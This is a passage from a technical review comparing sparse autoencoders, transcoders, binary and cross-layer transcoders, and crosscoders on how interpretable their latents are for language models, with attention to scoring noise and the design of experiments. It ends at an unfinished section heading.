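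With k = 16, the methods improved at similar rates as training data increased. Raising k to 50 helped the ordinary autoencoders substantially but the KL versions less, and the KL scores levelled off at around 72 million training tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL loss may be too easy to satisfy, leaving less to learn from. They plot the scores but don't give a table. If simulation scores vary as much between latents as they did in the GPT-2 study, gaps below about 0.04 could be noise.

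The autoencoders with k = 50 scored higher than the sparser ones with k = 16, which also complicates the explanation by sparsity. Perhaps scores peak at a moderate L0, or very sparse dictionaries need more training. Huang and colleagues found pure KL training at a disadvantage, but they used at most 144 million tokens, about a third as many as Braun and colleagues, and the gap might not persist in longer runs.

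### A short KL stage at the end of training

End-to-end training is expensive, so Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested whether a short final stage is enough. The dictionary first trains on squared error as usual. For the last 25 million tokens, the reconstruction loss becomes

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

where α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for each batch. If the squared error is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and the loss is ½ (2 + 2) = 2. The total stays on its old scale, so any sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. Unlike the downstream loss, this one penalises the error at the dictionary's own layer.

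This stage removed 20 to 50 percent of the increase in prediction loss caused by the dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B with k = 40, 80 and 160, it matched or beat using the combined loss for all of training, in about half the time, but it did worse with k = 20.

Karvonen also ran SAEBench on the dictionaries and lists the automated interpretability score among its measures, but the written results don't report or discuss it. They cover reconstruction and the tests that use labelled concepts, and the effects on those tests were mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU autoencoders got better at detecting concepts with single latents but worse at removing an unwanted concept. Changes for TopK autoencoders were smaller and inconsistent.

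Dictionaries trained on the combined loss throughout did worse on several of these tests, including absorption, although their prediction loss was similar. Karvonen suspects the order of the data is partly responsible. Ordinary training shuffles activations from many texts, whereas a KL loss needs whole passages, so neighbouring tokens end up in the same batch. Increasing the batch from 2 passages to 32 made little difference, but Karvonen tried this only in fine-tuning.

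The short stage probably changes interpretability scores very little. More than half of its benefit remained when Karvonen limited the change in the dictionary's weights to a rank-2 update, which can shift the latents' encoder directions only within a single plane. An update this restricted is unlikely to change what most latents respond to.

Researchers could measure how fine-tuning changes interpretability scores more precisely than they can compare two separately trained dictionaries. Because fine-tuning starts from existing latents, they could score the same latents before and after, removing most of the sampling noise.

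## Transcoders against autoencoders on the same MLP layers

An autoencoder takes an activation and reconstructs it, even when trained end to end. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it learns to imitate the layer's computation. In January 2025, a comparison on three families of language models found that transcoder latents scored 4 to 15 percentage points higher than those of autoencoders trained on the outputs of the same layers. That gap is too large to be scoring noise, but its cause is less clear because the two methods differ both in what they learn to do and in which activations they take as input.

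### What a transcoder reads and predicts

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to test transcoders in detail. Their version has the encoder, decoder and L1 penalty of the basic autoencoder but a different target. For a vector x that an MLP layer reads, the transcoder's output TC(x) has to match MLP(x) instead of x:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖h‖₁

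A transcoder is therefore an MLP layer itself, much wider than the original and with only a few units active at a time.

Each latent i has an encoder direction e_i in the space of MLP inputs and a decoder direction d_i in the space of MLP outputs. Later layers read the MLP's output through the residual stream, so apart from the rescaling before each layer, latent i contributes

h_i × (d_i · e_j)

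to the readout of a transcoder latent j in a later layer. The first factor depends on the text, but the second is fixed once training ends. If latent i fires with a strength of 3 and d_i · e_j is 0.5, its direct contribution is 1.5. Autoencoders don't give such a simple formula, because the original MLP and all its neurons lie between the latents on either side of it. This is the main reason for using transcoders, and it would hold even if their latents were no easier to describe.

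Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose added a linear path in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the January comparison. Their skip transcoder is

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the encoder and decoder matrices. W_skip takes the input directly to the output without passing through any latent.

The path helps because a plain transcoder can respond to small changes in x in only a few ways. As long as the same k latents stay active, a small change Δx alters the output by

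Σ d_i (e_i · Δx)

summed over the active latents. The result always lies in a space of at most k dimensions, whereas the original layer has thousands of neurons and can respond in many more. If part of the layer's computation is close to a fixed linear map, a plain transcoder has to use some of its k latents to approximate that map on every token. W_skip supplies the linear part at no cost in L0 and leaves the latents to represent the rest.

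An autoencoder can't use a skip connection, because setting W_skip to the identity matrix would let it copy its input perfectly without learning any latents.

### Fifty latents of each kind, rated blind

Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M with 50 from an autoencoder at the same layer. They looked at the text that activated each latent most strongly and recorded whether they saw a pattern, without knowing whether the latent came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

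| Rating | Transcoder | Autoencoder on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

In the rating, 82 percent of transcoder latents and 76 percent of autoencoder latents were rated interpretable. With so few latents, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +22 points. That range includes zero, but also a transcoder lead as large as any that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose later reported. Dunefsky and colleagues concluded only that transcoder and autoencoder latents were about equally interpretable.

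Their autoencoder read the MLP's inputs, although autoencoders for MLP layers usually read the outputs. They chose the inputs because a latent's activations depend only on its encoder, so the fairest comparison has both encoders reading the same vectors. To test reconstruction, they used autoencoders on MLP outputs. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel and both read the residual stream at the start of the block, so the autoencoder that read the MLP's inputs was close to an ordinary residual-stream autoencoder.

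Of the interpretable latents, 16 from the autoencoder but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. A difference this large would arise by chance only 1–2% of the time. Predicting the MLP's output may therefore favour latents that depend on context, at least in this layer. This would not necessarily give the transcoder a higher score, because single-token latents are easy to describe.

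### The comparison of January 2025

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained autoencoders, plain transcoders and skip transcoders on the same models and data, in five settings across Pythia, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them, using detection and fuzzing for 500 latents per dictionary and simulation for 50.

Skip transcoders scored higher than the autoencoders on fuzzing in every setting, by 15.1, 11.8, 11.1, 8.5 and 4.1 percentage points, with the smallest difference on Gemma 2 2B. Adding the skip path did not affect interpretability, so the advantage applies to transcoders in general.

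Reseed noise can't explain these leads. The SAEBench measurements imply a threshold of 0.016 to 0.022 for 500 latents, and even the lead on Gemma is 0.041. Fuzzing with a different judge may be noisier, but a gap of 0.041 would be within chance only if the scores of single latents had an SD of about 0.33, two and a half times the 0.13 found elsewhere. A gap of 0.111 would require an SD of about 0.9, which is impossible for a score that runs from 0 to 1.

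The simulation scores are much weaker evidence. In their end-to-end study, Braun and colleagues used 200 latents per dictionary and got intervals of about ±0.055 for a difference in simulation score. With 50 latents, the interval would be twice as wide, so a simulation lead of less than about 0.11 could be noise.

A dictionary could get better interpretability scores by leaving out whatever is hard to describe, but its reconstruction would suffer. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that, compared with autoencoders, plain transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output less well and skip transcoders reconstructed it better. Skip transcoders therefore did better on both interpretability and reconstruction, which is the strongest argument for them.

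Earlier results on plain transcoders were mixed. On GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as MLP-output autoencoders with the same L0. But they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the autoencoders. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders increased Gemma 2 2B's prediction loss more than autoencoders did at a fixed L0. They suggest that transcoders may work less well on larger models or on gated MLPs, which multiply two readouts of the input in each neuron. Alternatively, JumpReLU and other details of their training may have helped autoencoders more.

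### Training runs, dead latents and firing rates

Each lead comes from comparing single training runs, so variation between runs could also contribute. For the 4.1-point lead on Gemma to be due to chance, a design's mean score would need a standard deviation of about 0.015 between runs. An 11-point lead would require 0.04. Gerasimov and colleagues gained only 0.032 when they built a dictionary from latents that recurred in many runs. All five leads are also in the same direction. Chance variation in training could explain part of the Gemma result, but it is unlikely to explain the others.

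Dead latents make a dictionary effectively narrower and cause the live latents to fire more often at the same L0. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the average latent fires on one token in 1,024. If half the latents are dead, the live ones fire on one token in 512 on average.

Latents that fire often tend to be slightly harder to describe. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found this pattern at four layers of Gemma 3 1B in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. They measured it on residual-stream autoencoders, so it may be stronger or weaker for MLP layers.

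Even with equal L0 and no dead latents, two dictionaries can distribute their firings differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, 5.9 percent of transcoder latents closely matched single MLP neurons, and that these produced 57.9 percent of all firings. The mean firing rate of the other latents was therefore less than half the mean for the whole dictionary. A random sample consists mostly of these less active latents. If an autoencoder with the same L0 distributes its firings more evenly, its typical latent fires more often and will probably score a little lower.

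This effect is probably too small to explain a 10-point lead, since McDougall and colleagues describe the dependence on firing rate as slight. It could account for a noticeable part of a 4-point lead. Researchers could check by comparing only latents with similar firing rates.

### A much smaller gap on Gemma 2 2B

An independent comparison in October 2025 found almost no difference in automated scores. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) mainly asked whether trained dictionaries improve on the MLP's own neurons. They used existing Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, including a plain transcoder and an autoencoder on the MLP's output, and scored them with the SAEBench procedure. One researcher also rated 50 latents or neurons of each kind, without knowing their origin, from the ten texts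 that activated them most.

| Units | SAEBench score | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| Output autoencoder latents | 0.782 | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| MLP neurons, only the ten most active per token | 0.772 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| MLP neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 6 | 8 | 36 |

The transcoder leads by 0.008 on the automated scores, which is half the threshold of 0.016. Ye and colleagues give a spread of ±0.27 for these scores and label it two standard errors of the mean. But ±0.27 is almost exactly two standard deviations of the scores for single latents, so the means are probably much more precise than that label implies.

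A difference in scale between the two tests does not seem to account for the smaller lead. Suppose a transcoder's latents led by 0.041 on a balanced test only because the scorer recognised more of the activating passages. The hit rate would then be 0.082 higher. In the SAEBench mix of 4 activating and 10 random passages, the lead would shrink to 0.082 × 4/14, or 0.023, which is still almost three times the lead Ye and colleagues found.

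The studies also differ in their scoring, with one using fuzzing and the other a form of detection. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose used TopK dictionaries they trained themselves, while the Gemma Scope dictionaries use JumpReLU and may differ in L0. Dead latents are not the reason, since 98.8 percent of the autoencoder's latents and all of the transcoder's fired at least once. The two results suggest that the advantage on Gemma 2 2B is small and depends on how researchers train and score the dictionaries.

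The human rating favoured the transcoder more clearly. The rater found a pattern in 27 of its latents, compared with 15 of the autoencoder's, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 or 3 percent of the time. But most of the difference came from superficial latents, such as those that respond to a particular word or to punctuation. The transcoder had 11 conceptual latents, which respond to things like topic or sentiment, and the autoencoder had 9.

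Dunefsky and colleagues observed the reverse, with fewer single-token latents in their transcoder than in their autoencoder. The two studies used similar but not identical categories, and their models and raters were different. Their autoencoders also read different sites, which could matter if an MLP's input carries more information about the current token than its output does. The raters' standards certainly differed, since Dunefsky and colleagues found one transcoder latent in 50 uninterpretable, while the rater for Ye and colleagues found 23 uninterpretable.

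Gemma Scope 2 contains much of what a larger replication would need, but McDougall and colleagues published interpretability scores only for residual-stream autoencoders. Their results for transcoders concern reconstruction and circuits. Skip transcoders explained more of the variance than plain ones at the same L0. In a circuit traced for one prompt, the same number of latents also accounted for more of the total influence on the prediction when the transcoders had skip connections. The accompanying post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit analysis. These findings confirm the reconstruction advantage that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported, but they don't show whether transcoder latents are more interpretable than autoencoder latents.

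### Why the reading site could matter

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported higher interpretability scores for transcoders, which read the MLP's input, than for autoencoders, which read its output. They attribute the difference to the transcoder's objective, which is to model what the layer does instead of compressing an activation. But the interpretability score depends only on the encoder, so transcoders might score higher simply because describable patterns are easier to find in the MLP's input.

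One reason to expect this is that the MLP's output mixes the contributions of its neurons. Suppose neuron i fires with strength a_i and adds a_i v_i to the output, where v_i has length 1. An encoder that reads along v_i obtains

v_i · y = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (v_i · v_j)

An MLP's output sums the contributions of all its active neurons, so the other neurons interfere when an autoencoder tries to detect one of them. In an MLP without gating, a single input direction determines exactly how strongly each neuron responds. A transcoder's encoder reads the input and can use that direction, whereas an autoencoder on the output has to infer from the mixture which neurons fired.

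Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model whose neurons are sparse enough to serve as ground truth. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. In each MLP layer, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons fire on a token. The neurons are easy to describe. On a balanced test with 20 passages per neuron, 100 of them had a mean score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

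They then trained a transcoder and an output autoencoder for the third layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8, so that either could in principle have one latent per neuron. For every neuron, they found the latent whose decoder direction was most similar to the direction that the neuron writes. These are averages over three training seeds:

| Dictionary | Share of variance unexplained | Mean cosine similarity to the true directions |
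|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| Output autoencoder | 0.036 | 0.464 |

The cosine similarities varied by about 0.0001 between seeds. The transcoder also did better with k = 4 and k = 16, and when both dictionaries used BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. Since the neurons score so well, a dictionary closer to them is probably easier to describe, but Korznikov and colleagues did not score either dictionary.

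They attribute the transcoder's advantage to its training objective. They argue that the autoencoder should have had the easier task, because every output is a sum of eight fixed directions, all of which its decoder could represent. However, the autoencoder's encoder also has to work out which eight of the 8,192 neurons were active from a vector with only 256 dimensions.

Interference makes this difficult. Suppose the neurons write in random directions, seven fire at strength 1 and one at 0.5, and the encoder reads along the true directions. The readout of a silent neuron would have an SD of about √7.25 / √256, or 0.17, so among more than 8,000 silent neurons, about a dozen would have readouts above 0.5 by chance. A TopK encoder with k = 8 would usually drop the weak neuron and keep a silent one in its place. A trained encoder can adjust its directions to reduce this problem but can't eliminate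 it. The experiment therefore shows that transcoders recover such neurons better than output autoencoders do, but not how much of the advantage comes from the objective.

### Latents that copy neurons

Transcoders can also copy neurons in ordinary language models, because they take the same input vectors as those neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 latents contained matches for 78 percent of the neurons, and one with 256,000 latents contained matches for 93 percent.

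Copying would raise the transcoder's score only if the copied neurons were easy to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents on the "sort" test that Anthropic had used for autoencoder variants. The neurons did about as well as the latents when the passages came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. The scores of Ye and colleagues are consistent with this, since neurons scored 0.710 when all their activations counted and 0.772 when only the ten most active ones did.

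The copies typically fire about a third as often as their neurons, though, and in only some of the same contexts. A copy could therefore keep a neuron's clearest use and drop the rest, which would make it easier to describe than the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not score copies and other latents separately, so it is unknown which group accounts for the transcoder's high mean score.

The latents that don't copy neurons can also be very specific. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the dictionary latent and the neuron that best detected each phrase, and looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent fired on the right phrase in 76 percent of cases and the neuron in almost none. Such latents should get excellent scores. But they contributed little to the transcoder's match with the MLP's local behaviour, and a score that ignores the decoder can't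 measure that contribution.

### Separating the site from the objective

Comparing four dictionaries for the same MLP layer could distinguish between the two explanations. The dictionaries would need the same width, L0, training data and sparsity method. None would have a skip path, since autoencoders can't use one.

| | Reconstructs the vector it reads | Predicts the vector on the other side of the MLP |
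|---|---|---|
| **Reads the MLP's input** | Input autoencoder | Transcoder |
| **Reads the MLP's output** | Output autoencoder | Reverse transcoder |

The published lead is the transcoder's score minus that of the output autoencoder. Scoring an input autoencoder as well would split the lead into two parts:

lead = (transcoder − input autoencoder) + (input autoencoder − output autoencoder)

A transcoder and an autoencoder trained on the MLP's input read the same vectors, so the difference between their scores reflects the objective. Autoencoders trained on the MLP's input and output share an objective, so the difference between their scores reflects the site. Suppose the output autoencoder scores 0.70, the input autoencoder 0.78 and the transcoder 0.81. The site would then account for 0.08 of the transcoder's 0.11 lead over the output autoencoder, and the objective for 0.03. In that case,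 someone who only wanted latents that are easy to describe could get most of the benefit by moving an ordinary autoencoder to the MLP's input.

Training the reverse transcoder would show whether the objective has the same effect at both sites. It would probably reconstruct poorly, because an MLP's output does not contain everything in its input, but researchers could still score its latents. If it scored above the output autoencoder by about as much as the transcoder scored above the input autoencoder, the effects of objective and site would be additive.

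No study appears to have scored all four dictionaries, or even the three needed to separate the causes of the transcoders' lead. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an input autoencoder, using only 50 human ratings of each. Their estimate of the training objective's effect is 6 percentage points, plus or minus about 16. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose compared transcoders with output autoencoders, as did Ye and colleagues.

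In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the remaining pair, an input and an output autoencoder, together on the same MLP layers of several Pythia models, using TopK with k = 32. An extra loss term encouraged each output latent to depend on only a few input latents. On the odd-numbered layers of Pythia-410M, the fuzzing scores were very similar with and without this term, so pushing autoencoders to reflect the MLP's computation did not make their latents easier to describe. This is weak evidence against the idea that any objective concerned with computation improves the scores, but the extra term is quite different from a transcoder's loss.

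Farnik and colleagues left out transcoders, arguing that the two methods answer different questions and that no meaningful quantitative comparison is possible yet. That is reasonable for the question of which method explains an MLP better, but the methods can be compared straightforwardly on the narrower question of how well descriptions predict firing. Adding transcoders with the same width and k to their experiment would give the three scores needed to break the lead into its parts.

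In the 2024 study by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, residual-stream autoencoders scored slightly higher than MLP-output autoencoders, which is indirect evidence of how much the site affects scores. An MLP's input is a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so an autoencoder trained on that input would probably have a slight advantage too. If the advantage is only slight, it can't account for transcoders' leads of 8 to 15 points, and the training objective probably contributes a good deal to those. On Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders led by 4 points in one study and less than 1 in the other, the site could be the whole explanation. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose did not include residual-stream autoencoders in their comparison, although many researchers would use them if they didn't use transcoders.

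Smaller leads require larger samples. If each effect contributed half of an 11-point lead, 500 latents per dictionary would be enough to detect both. Half of the 4.1-point lead on Gemma is about 0.02, which is no larger than the detection threshold for 500 latents. With 2,000 latents per dictionary, sampling and scoring noise would fall to about 0.008, and variation between training runs would become the main concern.

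Most of the dictionaries needed for this comparison already exist for Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues released plain transcoders and MLP-output autoencoders for every layer of five models, with the same widths and target L0 values. For one combination of width and L0, they also released versions trained with other seeds at four layers of each model. The main gap is autoencoders on MLP inputs, which researchers would still have to train.

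## Binary and cross-layer transcoders

Binary and cross-layer transcoders are two transcoder variants from 2025. In a binary transcoder, each latent is either on or off, with no varying strength. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can write to many MLP layers instead of one. Researchers reported better interpretability scores for both, but the binary result depends on how one averages over latents, and the cross-layer result comes from tests other than detection and fuzzing.

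### Latents that are only on or off

Descriptions tend to fit a latent's strong activations better than its weak ones. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, give an example from a skip transcoder for SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, the latent fires inside Python docstrings, but its weaker activations also occur in many texts unrelated to code. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) measured a similar effect on 3,200 latents for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Detection accuracy was about 0.80 on the strongest examples and 0.71 on examples drawn evenly from all activations.

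The concern behind binary latents is that an ordinary dictionary can hide information that is hard to describe in the exact strengths of its latents. The binary skip transcoder removes the strengths:

f(x) = W₂ B(TopK(W₁x + b₁)) + W_skip x + b₂

The function B replaces every positive entry with 1. With k = 2, readouts of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 become 1, 1 and 0. B has no useful gradient because it jumps from 0 to 1, so training uses the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth curve, instead.

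Binary latents should be easier to describe because a mistaken firing adds much more error. If a latent's decoder direction has length 1 and is unrelated to the current target, an ordinary latent firing at a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared error, while a binary latent adds 1. However, a single binary latent can't represent differences of degree. Binary transcoders also disturbed the language model's predictions more than continuous ones did.

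### Scores with and without weighting

Quirke and colleagues trained binary and continuous skip transcoders on SmolLM2-135M with k between 16 and 128, using three training seeds for each. Llama 3.1 described 400 latents per transcoder, 100 from each of four layers, and judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages for each latent. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

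F1 has a high baseline on a balanced test, where a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.67. A scorer that recognises half of the activating passages and raises no false alarms gets the same F1, although its accuracy is 0.75 and the first scorer's is 0.50.

On fuzzing, the binary latents matched or beat the continuous ones at every k and in every layer tested. The ordering often reversed when the researchers weighted each latent by how often it fires. They plot the scores for the individual values of k without listing them, but give exact numbers for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, with k = 32:

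| F1 score | Binary | Continuous | Binary lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.101 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 | 0.143 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 | 0.169 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.032 |

On this model the ordering did not reverse. Weighting even increased the binary lead on fuzzing, though it removed most of the lead on detection. The unweighted fuzzing lead of 0.101 is far too large to come from the choice of 400 latents, but each design had only one training run on the larger model. (The two identical detection scores for the continuous transcoder may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

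### How weighting can reverse a ranking

An unweighted mean estimates how well descriptions work for a randomly chosen latent. A weighted mean estimates how well they work for a randomly chosen firing:

weighted score = Σ f_i s_i / Σ f_i

where f_i is how often latent i fires and s_i is its score. In this invented example, two dictionaries have two latents each and the same L0:

| Dictionary | Latent | Firings per 1,000 tokens | Score |
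|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | A | 10 | 0.95 |
| Binary | B | 90 | 0.65 |
| Continuous | C | 50 | 0.80 |
| Continuous | D | 50 | 0.70 |

The binary dictionary has a higher unweighted mean than the continuous dictionary (0.80 against 0.75). Its weighted mean is lower, at 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, while the continuous dictionary's is still 0.75.

Real binary transcoders had latents like B. In layer 9 of SmolLM2-135M, the most active binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, with no recognisable pattern, whereas no continuous latent fired on more than 10 percent. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information previously held in weak activations had moved into these binary latents.

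Weighted scores are also much noisier. Suppose a sample of 100 latents contains 99 that fire once in 1,000 tokens and one that fires on half of all tokens. That one latent accounts for 83 percent of the weight. If it scores 0.60 and the others score 0.90, the weighted mean is 0.65, but a sample without it would give 0.90. Such a latent is also hard to test because almost every passage activates it, leaving few non-activating passages for comparison.

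Which average is better depends on the purpose. Someone who inspects the latents active on a particular text mostly sees ones that fire often, so the weighted score better reflects what they see. In late layers, however, it would mostly describe latents that copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of Gemma 3 27B, these made up 37 percent of the transcoder latents but 83 percent of firings.

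Neither average measures a latent's effect on the model. Quirke and colleagues sorted binary latents by fuzzing score into groups with roughly equal numbers of firings, then switched off one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the model's prediction loss, but two groups with very high scores had a larger effect.

High scores can also hide exceptions. One binary latent with perfect detection and fuzzing scores fires on words such as "search" and "searching", but not on every use of them. The random contrast passages did not reveal these exceptions.

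Quirke and colleagues don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes. They suspect that some mixing of unrelated meanings can't be eliminated from neural activations. That conclusion is broader than the evidence, since the reversal occurred only on the smaller model, and better training might prevent the frequent latents. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire too often. Testing binary transcoders with such a penalty would show whether they keep their unweighted lead once those latents are gone.

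### Writing to several layers at once

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP layer, so a model with 17 MLP layers needs 17 transcoders. If the model strengthens the same information over several layers, each transcoder may learn its own latent for it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and found a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents. The paper's cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in the first layer that write directly to later layers.

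Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the latents at layer ℓ read, and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The cross-layer transcoder computes

h_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} D_{m→ℓ} h_m

Here W_ℓ is the encoder at layer ℓ, and D_{m→ℓ} is the decoder from latents at layer m to the MLP output at layer ℓ. For the third layer, this gives ŷ_3 = D_{1→3} h_1 + D_{2→3} h_2 + D_{3→3} h_3. A latent has one strength per token but a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. With 17 layers, there are 153 decoder matrices instead of 17.

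All layers train together on the loss

Σ_ℓ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ h_{ℓ,i})

The vector d_{ℓ,i} joins all the decoder directions of latent i at layer ℓ, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent incurs a penalty of about λ however many layers it writes to. Seven separate latents would incur a penalty of up to 7λ, which encourages merging them during training.

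Merging can also misrepresent the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small Boolean model whose workings were known, cross-layer transcoders could replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties encouraged this. An interpretability score can't detect the problem, because a "Copenhagen" latent is equally easy to describe whether or not the model uses that shortcut.

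### The sorting and contrastive tests

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons on a small 18-layer research model. They used the sorting and contrastive tests from Anthropic's 2024 comparison of autoencoder variants. In these tests, Claude predicts firing from examples, without a written description.

In the sorting test, Claude decides which of two randomly chosen latents a passage activates. This is easy if one latent responds to cake recipes and the other to unbalanced brackets in code. It is much harder if the two respond to slightly different kinds of recipe, but random pairs from a large dictionary are rarely that similar.

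For the contrastive test, Claude writes the pairs of nearly identical sentences from a list of about a hundred concepts, such as photosynthesis, gaslighting and the fall of the Roman empire. When a latent fires on only one sentence of a pair, Claude has to pick that sentence. Anthropic designed this test after noticing that a "flower" latent, for example, might fire on a description of one flower but not another.

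The two tests sample different latents. Sorting gives every latent the same chance of selection, like an unweighted score. A latent enters the contrastive test only if it fires on one sentence and not the other, so the test is more likely to include latents that fire often but leaves out those that fire on nearly everything. Unlike the weighted score, it would therefore mostly miss the most active binary latents.

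### Cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons

Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones on both tests and had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues plot the results without stating the size of the differences. Small differences could be noise, as in the earlier comparison of autoencoder variants, and would need repeated runs to confirm. For example, with 1,000 questions per dictionary and a score near 80 percent, two dictionaries must differ by about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

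The cross-layer design also has far more decoder weights for the same number of latents. With equal training compute, it did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others, so part of its advantage at equal width may come from the extra weights and compute. The distribution of latents across layers could also matter. Early-layer latents mostly respond to particular words or phrases, which are easy to recognise, although latents with several unrelated meanings are also more common in those layers. Scoring the two designs layer by layer would show whether cross-layer transcoders do better simply because more of their latents are in high-scoring layers.

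Neurons did substantially worse than both kinds of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues set neuron activations below a threshold to zero and tried many thresholds. A high threshold made neurons as easy to interpret as the smallest dictionaries, but the neurons then reproduced the MLP's output less accurately.

The gap was smaller in Shabalin and Piotrowski's sorting test on Gemma 3 4B. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two signs respond to nearly unrelated input directions. This separates two possible meanings before the test, which may have raised the neurons' scores.

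### Comparing these tests with detection and fuzzing

Scores on the sorting and contrastive tests aren't directly comparable with detection or fuzzing scores, even when the chance level is the same, because choosing between two options is easier than giving a yes-or-no answer about one. Suppose the scorer's evidence follows a normal distribution that shifts upwards when a latent fires. A shift large enough for 80 percent accuracy on balanced yes-or-no questions gives 88 percent on a choice between two equally difficult options.

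The options also differ in difficulty. Sorting usually contrasts two unrelated latents, the contrastive test uses two nearly identical sentences, and detection normally uses random passages. Because sorting leaves out the written description, a latent whose pattern is easy to recognise but hard to put into words could score well on sorting and poorly on detection. The tests can still show whether designs rank in the same order if researchers run them on the same dictionaries.

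### Open replications

No open replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published description scores for both kinds of transcoder. The largest comparison, in 2025, involved researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In their write-up, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors say that cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically. They measured the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the model's output that can be traced through latents instead of reconstruction errors. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error without improving the replacement score, which weakens the case for using them to trace circuits.

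In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trains cross-layer transcoders and writes descriptions of their latents. They trained one with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. They evaluated it by reconstruction and replacement score but didn't score the descriptions. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two designs preserved an image model's behaviour about equally well, but it didn't score descriptions either.

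Researchers could make the missing comparison with Gemma Scope 2, which has both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 270M and 1B. McDougall and colleagues initialised the cross-layer versions with latents from single-layer dictionaries rather than random weights, preferring latents that come early in a Matryoshka ordering and skipping near-duplicates in later layers. A difference in scores could therefore come partly from this selection. Scoring the selected latents before and after joint training would separate the effect of selection from the effect of training.

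## Crosscoders that read several layers or two models

A crosscoder latent can read activations from several layers of one model or from two models, and the crosscoder reconstructs the same activations it reads. A cross-layer transcoder latent instead reads one layer and writes to several MLP outputs. Several studies have scored descriptions of crosscoder latents, but mainly to compare one crosscoder with another.

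### One strength, several decoders

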